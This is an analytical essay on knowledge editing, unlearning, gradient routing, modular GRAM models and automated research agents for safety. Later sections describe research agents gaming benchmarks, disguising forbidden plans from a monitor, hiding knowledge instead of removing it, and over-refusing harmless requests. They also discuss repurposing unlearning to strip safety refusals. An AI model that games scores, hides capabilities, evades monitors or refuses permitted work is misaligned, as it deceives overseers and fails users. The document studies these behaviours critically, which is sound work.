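If a model stores a fact in particular layers, those layers should be the best place to change it. Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using 652 facts it could state correctly. They traced each fact to locate it in the model, then used ROME to replace it with a false one at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

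Edits at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, scored 99% on average, and edits at every other layer tested except the last scored above 96%. Tracing placed many of the facts in other layers, but the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

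Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts by making the true answer less probable without supplying a new one. Tracing again helped little, explaining at most another 3.2% of the variation in edit success across five versions of the task and four editing methods. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit may suppress the old fact without removing it.

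Better maps of a model's knowledge haven't led to better edits, so spillover from locating facts is less likely. But the maps are also less useful for safety, because they don't show a developer what to delete. The experiments covered short factual statements and models of up to 6 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues think interpretability will probably improve editing eventually, and they warn that editing could put harmful beliefs or dangerous knowledge into a model.

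The danger of someone using editing to insert a dangerous fact seems small, because they have to know the fact already and could put it in the prompt instead. Inserting false beliefs is more worrying, because people who download an edited model may not notice the change.

### Unlearning as a kind of editing

*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025, not the team that built WMDP) used editing methods to unlearn facts. It changed the answer for each fact to a refusal such as "I don't know" and compared the results with ordinary unlearning. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B, which was meant to forget 40 facts from pretraining. The score measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply, so it should be low for those 40 facts and high for others.

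| Method | Type | Forgotten facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Unlearning | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | Unlearning | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| ROME | Editing | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | Editing | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| WISE | Editing | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | Editing | 0.08 | 0.69 |

*Results from Li, Wang and colleagues.*

ROME and MEMIT destroyed nearly everything, including the facts to be kept, because both work badly over a long series of edits. Li and colleagues largely fixed this by joining several questions together and giving them a single refusal. Two newer editing methods, WISE and AlphaEdit, did better than gradient difference without joining questions, though not in every case. On Mistral 7B, gradient difference removed more than AlphaEdit but also damaged more of the other facts. When Llama 2 had learned the facts by fine-tuning, the score on the facts to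 be kept fell to 0.25 with AlphaEdit, compared with 0.80 with gradient difference.

Opinions differ on how editing generally compares with unlearning. In *EvoMU*, a paper on designing unlearning losses automatically, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) write that editing does worse than training with an unlearning loss. But they didn't include the editing methods ROME, MEMIT, WISE or AlphaEdit in their own comparisons.

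Edits that replace an answer with a refusal also aim to suppress knowledge rather than remove it. The edited model learns to reply "I don't know" but may still contain the fact. WISE keeps its edits in a separate memory beside the original weights, so someone who downloads the model could presumably ignore the edits.

Unlearning and knowledge editing share methods. AlphaEdit allows only changes that leave other stored knowledge intact, and Wang and colleagues' 2026 unlearning adapters rely on much the same idea. So far, unlearning seems to have taken more from editing than it has contributed. Editing researchers built these tools to correct mistakes and keep models up to date, and Li and colleagues are urging unlearning researchers to adopt them. Even a much better editing method would mainly make a model's facts more current, which helps a commercial product but doesn't make the model better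 at reasoning.

### Deciding in advance where knowledge goes

A developer can decide before training which weights will hold a model's knowledge of virology, rather than searching for it in the finished model. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by controlling which texts can change which weights. In ordinary training, the program works backwards through the layers after each prediction to calculate how every weight should change. Gradient routing blocks part of this backward calculation according to the text's label, without changing how the model reads the text or makes predictions. If virology text can change only a small reserved region of weights, most of the virology should end up there, and the developer can delete the region after training.

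The region can collect knowledge beyond what the labels cover. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and restricted the updates for a single token, "California", to one number in its activations. Afterwards, the tokens most aligned with that number also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, whose updates they had not restricted. Adding to that number made the model write about California, so the same region can be used to make a model write about a subject as well as to remove it.

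Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once a region has learned something useful about a subject, it also helps the model predict unlabelled text on that subject, which reduces the errors and so the amount that other weights learn from that text. If absorption works reliably, it can isolate knowledge from hazardous documents that a filter would miss. In a small model trained on children's stories, gradient routing was better than filtering at removing knowledge of forest stories whenever some of those stories lacked labels. However, it also made the model perform worse on the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text that Cloud and colleagues routed.

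Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome", "cell" and "vaccine", to a small part of the first eight layers and then deleted that part. At first, the deletion raised the loss slightly more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology (by 1.69). They then trained the model briefly on web text to repair it, and on two hazardous papers to test whether the knowledge would return. After that, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before deletion on hazardous biology, but only 0.03 higher on web text. The hazardous knowledge was at least partly separate from the rest, but retraining on two papers is a very weak attack.

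### Masking the weights themselves

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, apply the block at a different point. The earlier method interrupts the backward calculation partway, which also distorts the updates to earlier layers and still lets some hazardous text change weights outside the region. Selective gradient masking first calculates all the updates normally and then discards the unwanted ones. A training step on the text x changes a weight w by

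−η · m(x, w) · ∂ℓ(x)/∂w

where η is the step size and ℓ(x) is the loss on the text. The mask m is 0 if x has a hazard label and w lies outside the reserved region, and 1 otherwise. When x has a label that marks it as harmless, the program also switches the reserved region off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. Unlabelled text trains the whole model.

Shilov and colleagues used this to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved for biology one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units. They compared the result with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did, but preserved more knowledge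 of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter.

The knowledge was also slow to return after masking. Retraining the masked model to the level of an unfiltered one took 92 million biology tokens, the same as after strict filtering. It took 85 million after weak filtering and 13 million after RMU, the WMDP team's unlearning method. Masking may have done better than weak filtering partly because it produced a slightly worse model overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared masked and weakly filtered models with the same general performance, the two recovered at about the same rate in the later stages.

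They also measured how much hazardous knowledge ends up outside the reserved region. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The rest of the model learned about as much Spanish from these as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many. The share of knowledge that ended up outside the region fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If this trend continues, missing labels will matter less in larger models, but the models tested are thousands of times smaller than leading ones.

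Masking slowed the Wikipedia model's general learning about as much as cutting training compute by 5% to 6% would, but a single training run produces both the complete model and a version without the reserved region.

### GRAM, step by step

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, extends this from two models to many. It is the method behind their model with switchable components for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, and it works as follows:

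1. They start with an ordinary language model, the core, and add four small MLPs to each layer, one for each domain. Each of these modules is about a tenth of the size of the core's own MLP.
2. They label every batch of training text as general or as belonging to one of the domains.
3. On general text, the core runs and learns. In a fifth of these batches, a randomly chosen module runs and learns too, so that the core gets used to working with modules on or off.
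4. On virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the core does so only half the time.
5. When someone uses the finished model, the developer chooses which modules to switch on.

If E_1 is the core's MLP, E_2 to E_5 are the modules and h is the input, each of these layers calculates

output = E_1(h) + m_2·E_2(h) + … + m_5·E_5(h)

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. A public chatbot could run with all four off and a vaccine laboratory's version with only m_2 on.

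Roland and colleagues measure a model's performance with a compute ratio, which is the fraction of an ordinary model's training run needed to reach the same loss. This is roughly the inverse of Rathi and Radford's compute slowdown. A ratio of 1 means the model matches the ordinary one, and the ratio should be as low as possible on a removed domain.

Their smallest experiment, with 26 million parameters, used children's stories and treated four topics, such as alien encounters, as the domains.

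| Method | Other stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, separate models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA branches | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

*Compute ratios from Roland and colleagues.*

GRAM closely matched filtering, while retraining undid almost all of the unlearning. The ratios for removed topics stayed fairly high because a story about aliens is mostly ordinary language, which the core learns from other stories.

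### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, on real text in the four domains. They increased the training data with model size, up to about 99 billion tokens. At every size, they compared a GRAM model that kept only virology with a model trained on data filtered for the same purpose.

As in the experiments with medical text and viral proteins, filtering reduced performance on the removed domains more as models grew, while general performance stayed close to that of an unfiltered model. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering throughout.

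The evidence from the largest models is weaker. Roland and colleagues trained each kind of model only once at 2 billion parameters and once at 5 billion, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology. They attribute this to a change in how they combined batches, and think the true figure would be close to the one for data filtering.

Their retraining test is also mild. It uses about half a million tokens from each removed domain at every model size, while O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with 305 million tokens. Because the test stays the same size while the pretraining data grows, larger models would probably seem more resistant regardless of the method. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or compute could partly restore even a filtered model.

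GRAM had its clearest advantage when labels were missing. With half the labels gone, a 400-million-parameter GRAM model had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed domains, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

### What the fivefold saving is a saving on

With four domains, a model has five basic versions: the core alone, and the core with any one module. Filtering requires a separate training run for each version, so its training costs five times as much as GRAM's. GRAM also lets the developer switch on any combination of the four modules, which makes 16 versions. For a developer who wanted all 16, filtering would cost 16 times as much.

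But this saving applies only to developers who would otherwise have trained several restricted models, which Roland and colleagues themselves call prohibitively costly for the largest systems. A developer who planned to train one unrestricted model saves nothing and gets a slightly weaker core. Developers can also save by using the LoRA method in the table, which trains one core and then adds a small adapter for each domain, at the same total cost as GRAM. LoRA matched GRAM in most of the larger tests, but did worse when several adapters were on together or labels were missing.

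The saving therefore makes restriction affordable more than it makes capability affordable. Whether that reduces the amount of dangerous capability in use depends on what the developer would have done instead:

- A company that would have given every customer the full model now gives most of them a model without virology, which is a gain in safety.
- A company that would have filtered virology out entirely now has a model that knows it. Trusted users benefit, but someone who steals the complete weights gets the virology module too, whereas a filtered model has no such module to steal.

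GRAM could also be used for purposes other than restricting dangerous knowledge. Roland and colleagues used Lisp as a stand-in for niche or proprietary code. An AI company could train a module on its own code, switch it on for its engineers and research agents, and leave it out of the public model. This would protect trade secrets, and it could also make the company's internal agents better at building the next model. The company could already fine-tune a private copy for that purpose, so GRAM would only make this more convenient and perhaps improve the results somewhat.

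### Does separation make a model more capable?

The results so far suggest that dividing a model into modules doesn't make it better in general. If it did, GRAM would spill over into capabilities much more. On general text, GRAM's compute ratios were between 0.94 and 0.99 in most tests, just below an ordinary model trained with the same compute. They were around 0.88 in a series of tests with 4 to 20 story topics.

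The one partial exception is a 200-million-parameter run that used the improved way of combining batches. In that run, GRAM had a compute ratio of 1.11 on the domain text it was supposed to keep, so it learned this text better than the ordinary model. Each domain made up only 0.25% of the training text, and a dedicated module may help a model learn such rare material. But this was a single run, the model had extra parameters for the domain text, and its compute ratio on general text was still only 0.99.

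Another experiment points to which part of the method helps. Roland and colleagues varied how often the core learned from domain text, using the children's stories:

| Core learns from domain text | Other stories | Kept topics | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

*Compute ratios from Roland and colleagues.*

Without topic isolation, everything improved, including the model's knowledge of the topics targeted for removal. A developer interested only in capability would therefore add the modules but leave out the isolation, which is the part safety research contributed.

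Capability researchers also had the idea of adding modules before GRAM. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised components, are older than gradient routing. DEMix, an earlier method that GRAM draws on, gives each domain its own component. It did very badly in the comparison because it has no shared core, so each component had to learn basic language from its own small share of the text. GRAM fixes this by combining a large core with small modules, which might be useful to others who train models on very unequal amounts of text. But Roland and colleagues expect that putting GRAM into production will take considerable effort, and say that leading developers may prefer to avoid the complexity. That would limit both its spillover into capabilities research and its use for safety.

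Gradient routing could spill over more through the training of agents. Cloud and colleagues trained a simple agent to reach a diamond rather than a ghost on a five-by-five grid. The supervisor could see which one the agent had reached only some of the time. They routed the two behaviours into separate components, then used only the diamond component. When the supervisor could see 5% of the outcomes, this worked about as well as other methods did with six times as much supervision. Human judgements are expensive, so a method that needed fewer of them would help anyone who trains agents commercially. However, the grid task is much simpler than commercial work, and the approach requires the agent to keep behaving sensibly after losing a component.

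### Turning removal against safeguards

Whoever runs an unlearning method chooses the forget set, which usually contains hazardous biology or private records but could contain examples of a model behaving safely. Batorski and Swoboda warn in *EvoMU* that others could repurpose unlearning to remove safety behaviours. Better methods might also make this misuse more precise, since a technique that removes virology knowledge with less damage to the rest of biology might remove refusals while better preserving the model's other abilities and behaviours.

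How much this adds depends on what attackers can already do, which is a great deal with open-weight models. Existing tampering methods such as fine-tuning worked on every model Hossain and colleagues tested, with little loss of general knowledge.

Unlearning might let attackers remove a safeguard more precisely, but they gain little from this if they can already remove it without making the model much less capable. Repurposing unlearning this way therefore probably adds only slightly to the risk at present.

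That could change if tamper resistance improves enough for a safeguard to survive ordinary fine-tuning. Attackers would then look for a way around it in unlearning research, among other places, because that research studies how to remove something a model has learned thoroughly. How much today's unlearning research helps attackers would therefore depend partly on whether other safety research succeeds.

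Localisation can also help defenders. Cloud and colleagues cite work that repaired a maliciously fine-tuned model by removing the neurons most involved in its harmful behaviour. Localisation during training also gives an attacker little to exploit, because only the developer controls pretraining. If a company deletes GRAM's virology module before releasing a model, an attacker can't switch the module back on and has to teach the model virology.

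The risk would be greater if a developer used the same technique to put a safeguard in a separate module, for example to study refusals or to turn them off for trusted users. That would be convenient on the developer's own servers, but in an open-weight model, anyone could delete the module without training data or fine-tuning.

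## What happens when AI agents optimise forgetting and retention scores?

People have to choose what a model should forget, but a program can search for the unlearning method. It can fine-tune a model with each candidate method and automatically score the result on two tests, one for forgetting and one for retention. Batorski and Swoboda give this automatic evaluation as a reason for automating unlearning. They write that open-ended research by AI systems often depends on costly human feedback instead.

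The drawback is that a search will improve the two scores whether or not the model has lost any knowledge.

### An early test on photographs of faces

In 2025, agents did badly at this work. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-BENCH*, gave language-model agents seven tasks from recent machine-learning competitions. (They are not the team that studied novices using language models.) Each agent received a description of the problem, working baseline code and a development set on which to try its ideas. It could edit the method but not the evaluation scripts, and it never saw the final test data. Its result on each task became

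score = 100 × (agent − baseline) / (best human − baseline)

so that 0 means no improvement on the baseline and 100 means matching the best human entry.

One task used unlearning for its original purpose, protecting privacy. An image classifier had learned to guess people's age groups from photographs of their faces, and the agent had to make it behave as if it had never trained on some of the photographs. The organisers compared the result with classifiers retrained without those photographs. This is a much better standard than a low test score, and retraining is feasible for a small image classifier.

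| Agent | Score on unlearning |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.2 |
| Gemini (December 2024) | 5.6 |
| o3-mini | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | −18.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −94.7 |
| GPT-4o with an idea from a human researcher | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o with an idea from another AI model | 11.8 |

*Best of eight attempts, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below the baseline by almost as much as the best human entry scored above it, though it came first or joint first on four of the other six tasks. Its method first raised the classifier's loss on the photographs to be forgotten, then fine-tuned the classifier on the rest. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it should have done both in every training step, as gradient difference does.

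These models are long out of date, but another of the study's findings still helps explain why unlearning appeals to people who build research agents. When a language model rated how innovative the agents' methods were, its ratings had almost no correlation with how well the methods worked (−0.06). Automated tests, such as unlearning's forgetting and retention scores, are far more useful than a model's opinion of an idea.

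### Sixty-five losses in under a day

EvoMU, which Batorski and Swoboda published in February 2026, gives the AI a much narrower job. A fixed program runs the experiments, and a language model only writes the losses. That model is Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model with 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of earlier automated research. The search works as follows:

1. The model writes ten losses as short Python functions. Each may use only the average log-probabilities of forget-set and retain-set text under the current model and the original one. Each also states how long to train.
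2. The program discards any function that doesn't run and uses each of the others to fine-tune a fresh copy of the target model.
3. It tests every copy and calculates a score, s = ½ · utility + ½ · forgetting.
4. It returns the five best losses to the language model with their training curves and test results, and the model writes five variants of each.
5. It takes the three best of those 25 variants, and the model writes ten variants of each.

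That makes 10 + 25 + 30 = 65 losses. A whole search takes 10 to 20 hours on two A100 chips, or about 9 to 18 minutes per loss.

Some of the early proposals were nonsense and would have made the forget set more probable. The selection steps had removed all of these by the final round. Refinement wasn't always needed to match human designs. On the smaller version of TOFU, the benchmark about fictional authors, the best of a batch of unrefined proposals seemed to do as well as earlier methods.

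### Forgetting to the level of chance

For hazardous knowledge, Batorski and Swoboda tested unlearning on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, measuring forgetting with the biology part of WMDP and utility with MMLU. They also applied the loss that EvoMU had found for TOFU, unchanged. The last column below is the equal-weight score, with MMLU accuracy as utility and the share of wrong answers on WMDP as forgetting.

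| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | Equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 65% | 46.0 |
| Gradient difference | 27% | 26% | 49.5 |
| EvoMU | 25% | 53% | 64.0 |
| EvoMU, loss found on TOFU | 33% | 62% | 64.5 |

*Accuracies from Batorski and Swoboda. For EvoMU, the score is (75 + 53) / 2 = 64.*

EvoMU lowered accuracy on hazardous questions to the level of guessing. SimNPO, the best earlier method by that measure, did the same but left MMLU accuracy at 44%, about 19 points above guessing. EvoMU left it 28 points above guessing, a clear improvement by the usual standards. But the original model scored 40 points above guessing, so EvoMU still removed 30% of the general knowledge that MMLU measures.

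The equal-weight score is a poor guide to these trade-offs. Gradient difference left a model that does little better than guessing on either test, yet it scores higher than the original. Random guessing would too, with (75 + 25) / 2 = 50. The two versions of EvoMU score almost the same, even though one has no measurable hazardous knowledge and much less general knowledge, while the other keeps 8 of its original 48 points above guessing on WMDP and nearly all of its margin on MMLU.

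Xu and colleagues recommend setting separate limits in advance for the target's remaining influence, the utility the model must keep and the change in unrelated behaviour. A model has to meet all three limits, however well it does on any one of them. If a developer allowed at most 30% on WMDP biology and required at least 60% on MMLU, none of the methods that Batorski and Swoboda tested on WMDP would pass.

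The utility half of a score can hide losses when it averages several measurements. On TOFU, utility combines nine. EvoMU raised it from 0.62 to 0.65, above the original model's level, but the model got worse at answering questions about the authors it was supposed to remember. The overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.90. When Batorski and Swoboda trained every candidate for longer, the overlap fell to 0.66, but utility was still 0.63.

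### What the search had found

The best loss for WMDP, which EvoMU trained for 300 steps, was

L(θ) = 1.5 · [log p_θ(forget) − log p_0(forget)] − [log p_θ(retain) − log p_0(retain)]

where p_θ is the model in training, p_0 is the original model and each term is an average over the data. Batorski and Swoboda credit the comparison with the original model for keeping the training stable. But the original model never changes, so the p_0 terms are constants and have no effect on the gradient. Without them, and with F and R again standing for the average losses on the two sets, the formula becomes

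L(θ) = −1.5 · F(θ) + R(θ)

This is gradient difference with a retain weight of α = 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The loss found on TOFU also reduces to gradient difference, with α = 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

The form of the loss is the same, so the large gap between EvoMU and gradient difference in the table must come from the weight, the stopping point and other training details. Finding good settings is still useful, especially a good stopping point, because gradient difference has no lower limit and ruins the model if training goes on too long. Batorski and Swoboda argue that EvoMU finds new losses rather than just tuning old ones, because an extensive search over SimNPO's settings on a harder version of TOFU did not match EvoMU. That may be true on that benchmark, where EvoMU's loss contains exponentials that change the gradient, but it doesn't hold for WMDP.

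The rules of the search also excluded RMU, one of the best-known methods, because it changes a model's internal activations and EvoMU's losses could use only the model's output probabilities. The WMDP comparison leaves RMU out too. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, RMU left Llama 3 8B with 31.2% on WMDP biology and 65.8% on general knowledge, which would give an equal-weight score of 67.3. This score is only roughly comparable with EvoMU's because their general-knowledge test left out subjects related to biosecurity, but it suggests that 65 automated attempts did worse than a method people had published two years earlier, probably because the search couldn't produce it.

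### Passing without forgetting

Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, used biology papers for unlearning and the WMDP questions for testing. Batorski and Swoboda describe the WMDP biology questions as the forget set and don't mention holding any out for the final test. If they held none out, training directly lowered the probability of the tested answers. A model could then reach 25% by learning to withhold those answers while keeping its other knowledge of pathogens.

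The scoring formula even gives a higher score to a model that withholds hazardous knowledge than to one that lacks it. If a method removed all of this Llama model's hazardous knowledge and nothing else, the model would get 25% on WMDP by guessing, and its score under the formula would be (75 + 65) / 2 = 70. A model that got every hazardous question wrong would score (100 + 65) / 2 = 82.5, but it could do that only by recognising the right answers and avoiding them. EvoMU's model ended up at chance, so it doesn't seem to have gone this far, though the formula would not have prevented it.

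Multiple-choice tests also offer easier shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP biology, so a model that has never read any virology could get that score by following this rule. A model that has kept all its virology knowledge but learned to answer "A" whenever a question looks hazardous would score about 25%, if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. By WMDP score, the model hiding its knowledge would look 21 points safer than the model that has none.

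MMLU doesn't rule out this shortcut, because the second model can answer normally whenever a question looks harmless. An agent can find the shortcut without intending to deceive, by trying many methods and keeping whichever scores best. Since fine-tuning tends to hide knowledge before it removes any, the method it keeps will probably be one that hides knowledge.

### Eight hundred steps

Batorski and Swoboda tested relearning by retraining the unlearned models for 1,000 steps on a random fifth of the forget set and measuring accuracy on WMDP biology along the way. The models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO recovered quickly. The accuracy of EvoMU's model hardly changed for about 800 steps, after which all three models ended up at similar levels. They conclude that EvoMU forgets more thoroughly.

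The delay helps against an attacker who gives up early, but it isn't good evidence that the knowledge was removed. The experiment didn't include a model that had never learned the material, so we can't tell how much of the recovery was new learning. The attack also used only one learning rate, a fiftieth of the one used for unlearning, whereas Lee and colleagues tried ten rates. A higher rate might have made the delay considerably shorter than 800 steps.

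The formula suggests another explanation for the delay. NPO and SimNPO push a passage's probability down less strongly as the passage becomes less probable. EvoMU's loss pushes just as hard until training stops, so it may leave the correct answers with far lower probabilities. Retraining would then have to raise those probabilities a long way before they overtook the alternatives, and accuracy would stay flat until they did. If so, the answers were more strongly suppressed but still in the model. Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains the model on some facts and then evaluates it on unrelated ones, could help show whether this explanation is right.

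### A larger experiment with more precautions

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, took gaming much more seriously. (They are not the team that filtered text about weapons.) Their experiment, which Anthropic published in August 2026, set agents to work on ten ways in which a model can misbehave: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Five of them worked on the same failure for up to 48 hours, after four other agents had surveyed the literature. One round went like this:

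1. The agent chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results.
2. A monitor, also an AI model, read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or learned from a larger model's output.
3. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result where all five agents could see it.

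The scoring differed from EvoMU's in an important way. For each of three to five benchmarks, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (trained − untrained) / (1 − untrained)

They then took the geometric mean of the results. Because this multiplies the results together, a method that showed no improvement on one benchmark scored zero, however well it did on the others.

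The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions. Another benchmark was hidden from them entirely, under a separate user account that only the scoring program could read. Chen and colleagues used it to choose among the leading methods, then checked the chosen one with Petri, a tool in which another AI model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour. They had not used Petri to select anything, so its results were a fair test.

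For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the selected methods also helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts.

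Much of the effort at the top of the leaderboard added little safety. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 8.7 for prompt injection. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. For deception, the mid-ranked method scored 5.4, slightly better than the winner's 5.7. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each of these two failures, so the pattern is tentative.

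### What the agents tried, and what the checks missed

A second monitor searched the agents' complete records, including their reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent trained the same model again in the hope of a better score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these behaviours. Among these cases, only a lucky re-run reached the top three on any leaderboard, and none of the reported methods came from cheating. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

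The check on general ability had a larger flaw. It rejected a method only when a drop was statistically significant, and with 200 or 300 questions per test, it could miss a loss of up to about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods scored lower on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. EvoMU's 12-point loss on MMLU might also have passed this check.

The most important finding for unlearning came from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues removed one of their own precautions and had a team of agents work on prompt injection with a single benchmark as the target. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others that the agents hadn't worked on. The method's score would have been about 20% with an ordinary average of the three, but is zero with the geometric mean.

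Three more teams each targeted one jailbreak benchmark, and each improved on its own benchmark but gained almost nothing on the others. The easiest way to raise the score was to refuse more requests of every kind. On one benchmark, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for refusing too many harmless requests had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted. An unlearning agent can similarly lower a model's WMDP score by damaging its knowledge of all of virology, or even all of biology, if the retention score covers too little of either.

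### From behaviour to knowledge

None of the ten failures involves hazardous knowledge, so applying these results to unlearning is an inference. All ten concern what a model tends to do, and reliably changing a tendency is often sufficient. If a model stops flattering users in every situation that anyone tests, it hardly matters that it still can. But someone who publishes a model's weights has to worry about abilities the model keeps and no longer shows. The geometric mean, the hidden benchmark and Petri all test whether a change carries over to new situations, but not whether retraining would undo it. Chen and colleagues say they didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

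It seems likely that similar agents would produce much better WMDP and MMLU scores than EvoMU did. They could change activations as well as output probabilities, read the literature and build on one another's results. Whether they would remove anything depends on the tests. An automated programme for unlearning would need at least these:

- **Hidden questions in more than one format.** New questions would catch a model that had learned to withhold particular answers. Asking for written answers would catch tricks with option letters and lengths.
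- **A floor at chance.** A score well below 25% should count as evidence of hidden knowledge, not as extra forgetting.
- **Neighbouring subjects.** Separate limits for college biology and harmless virology would expose damage that hardly affects MMLU as a whole.
- **Relearning at many learning rates.** The tester should compare the recovery with that of a model that never saw the material, at least in small models where one is affordable.
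- **Independent facts.** Recovering facts that the retraining never mentioned would show that they were still in the weights.

The retraining tests are too slow to run on every candidate. Suppose that each of EvoMU's 65 losses had trained for 300 steps, for a total of 19,500. Attacking one model the way Lee and colleagues did, with 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, takes 5,000 steps. Attacking all 65 models would increase the total training almost eighteenfold, but attacking only the final three would add 15,000 steps, which is less than the search used. However, by the time the final three are tested, the search may already have discarded methods that remove knowledge in favour of those that suppress it well. A reasonable compromise would be to run a short, weak attack on every candidate and a strong one on the finalists.

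Agents can also overfit to any test they repeatedly optimise against. For example, if a relearning test always uses the same learning rate, an agent may find a method that resists relearning only at that rate. This is a good reason to hold out one test when selecting methods, as Chen and colleagues did.

### Would better elicitation help capability research?

Better tests of whether a model has lost knowledge require better methods for eliciting that knowledge, and developers also want such methods for their products. A relearning test shows only what one attack recovered, so a developer who wants to claim that the knowledge is gone also has to make competent attempts to recover it with prompts and changes to the model's activations.

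The checks differ a good deal in how commercially useful they would be. Hidden virology questions have almost no commercial use. A better way to undo unlearning also has little, because companies don't usually unlearn abilities they want to sell. General methods for finding abilities that a model has but rarely shows would be more valuable, since they might also bring out better mathematics or programming.

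The alignment agents used methods close to this. They couldn't copy a stronger model, so 74% of their methods trained the target partly on text it had written. In the work on sycophancy, ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the gap. When Chen and colleagues also allowed self-distillation, in which the model learns to match its own predictions from a better setting, the figure rose to 18.7%. With no restrictions it reached 26.4%, chiefly because the agents first changed the model's activations to make it less sycophantic, then trained the original model to imitate the changed version. The model could already give the better answers, and training made it give them more often.

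Someone could try the same method on reasoning, with a careful version of a model as the teacher. But the agents took most of the method's components from published work, and 98% of their sycophancy methods followed a single line of earlier research. Removal researchers would have to discover something new about elicitation before capability researchers gained much from their work. Some of what removal researchers need is also of little use to capability researchers. A tester needs only one attack in a hundred to recover the knowledge, even if it ruins the model, while a company needs a method that works reliably and does no harm.

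### Does this work improve research agents in general?

Running an existing agent on unlearning doesn't improve the agent. Batorski and Swoboda used Qwen3-4B-Thinking unmodified, and Chen and colleagues used an existing Claude model. Both teams built a system around the model, and most of that work isn't specific to safety. In the sycophancy experiment, Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time. Without the shared leaderboard and forum, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. Among agents without internet access, those with a literature survey reached 29.4% and those without one reached 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact differences mean little. Still, a team working on capabilities could adopt both features unchanged.

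Capabilities research could reuse the tests too. The check on general ability already measured MMLU, school mathematics and instruction-following after every training run. If someone made those scores the target, the same agents would be trying to build a more capable model.

That person wouldn't have needed safety researchers to think of it. Batorski and Swoboda point to AlphaTensor, which searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, and Eureka, in which a language model wrote reward functions for training other AI systems. Both used automatic scores to guide a search before EvoMU did. Batorski and Swoboda also suggest that researchers could design many other parts of deep-learning systems the way EvoMU designs losses. The spillover from EvoMU is the time that their example and published code save others, which is probably not much for a large company with its own agents.

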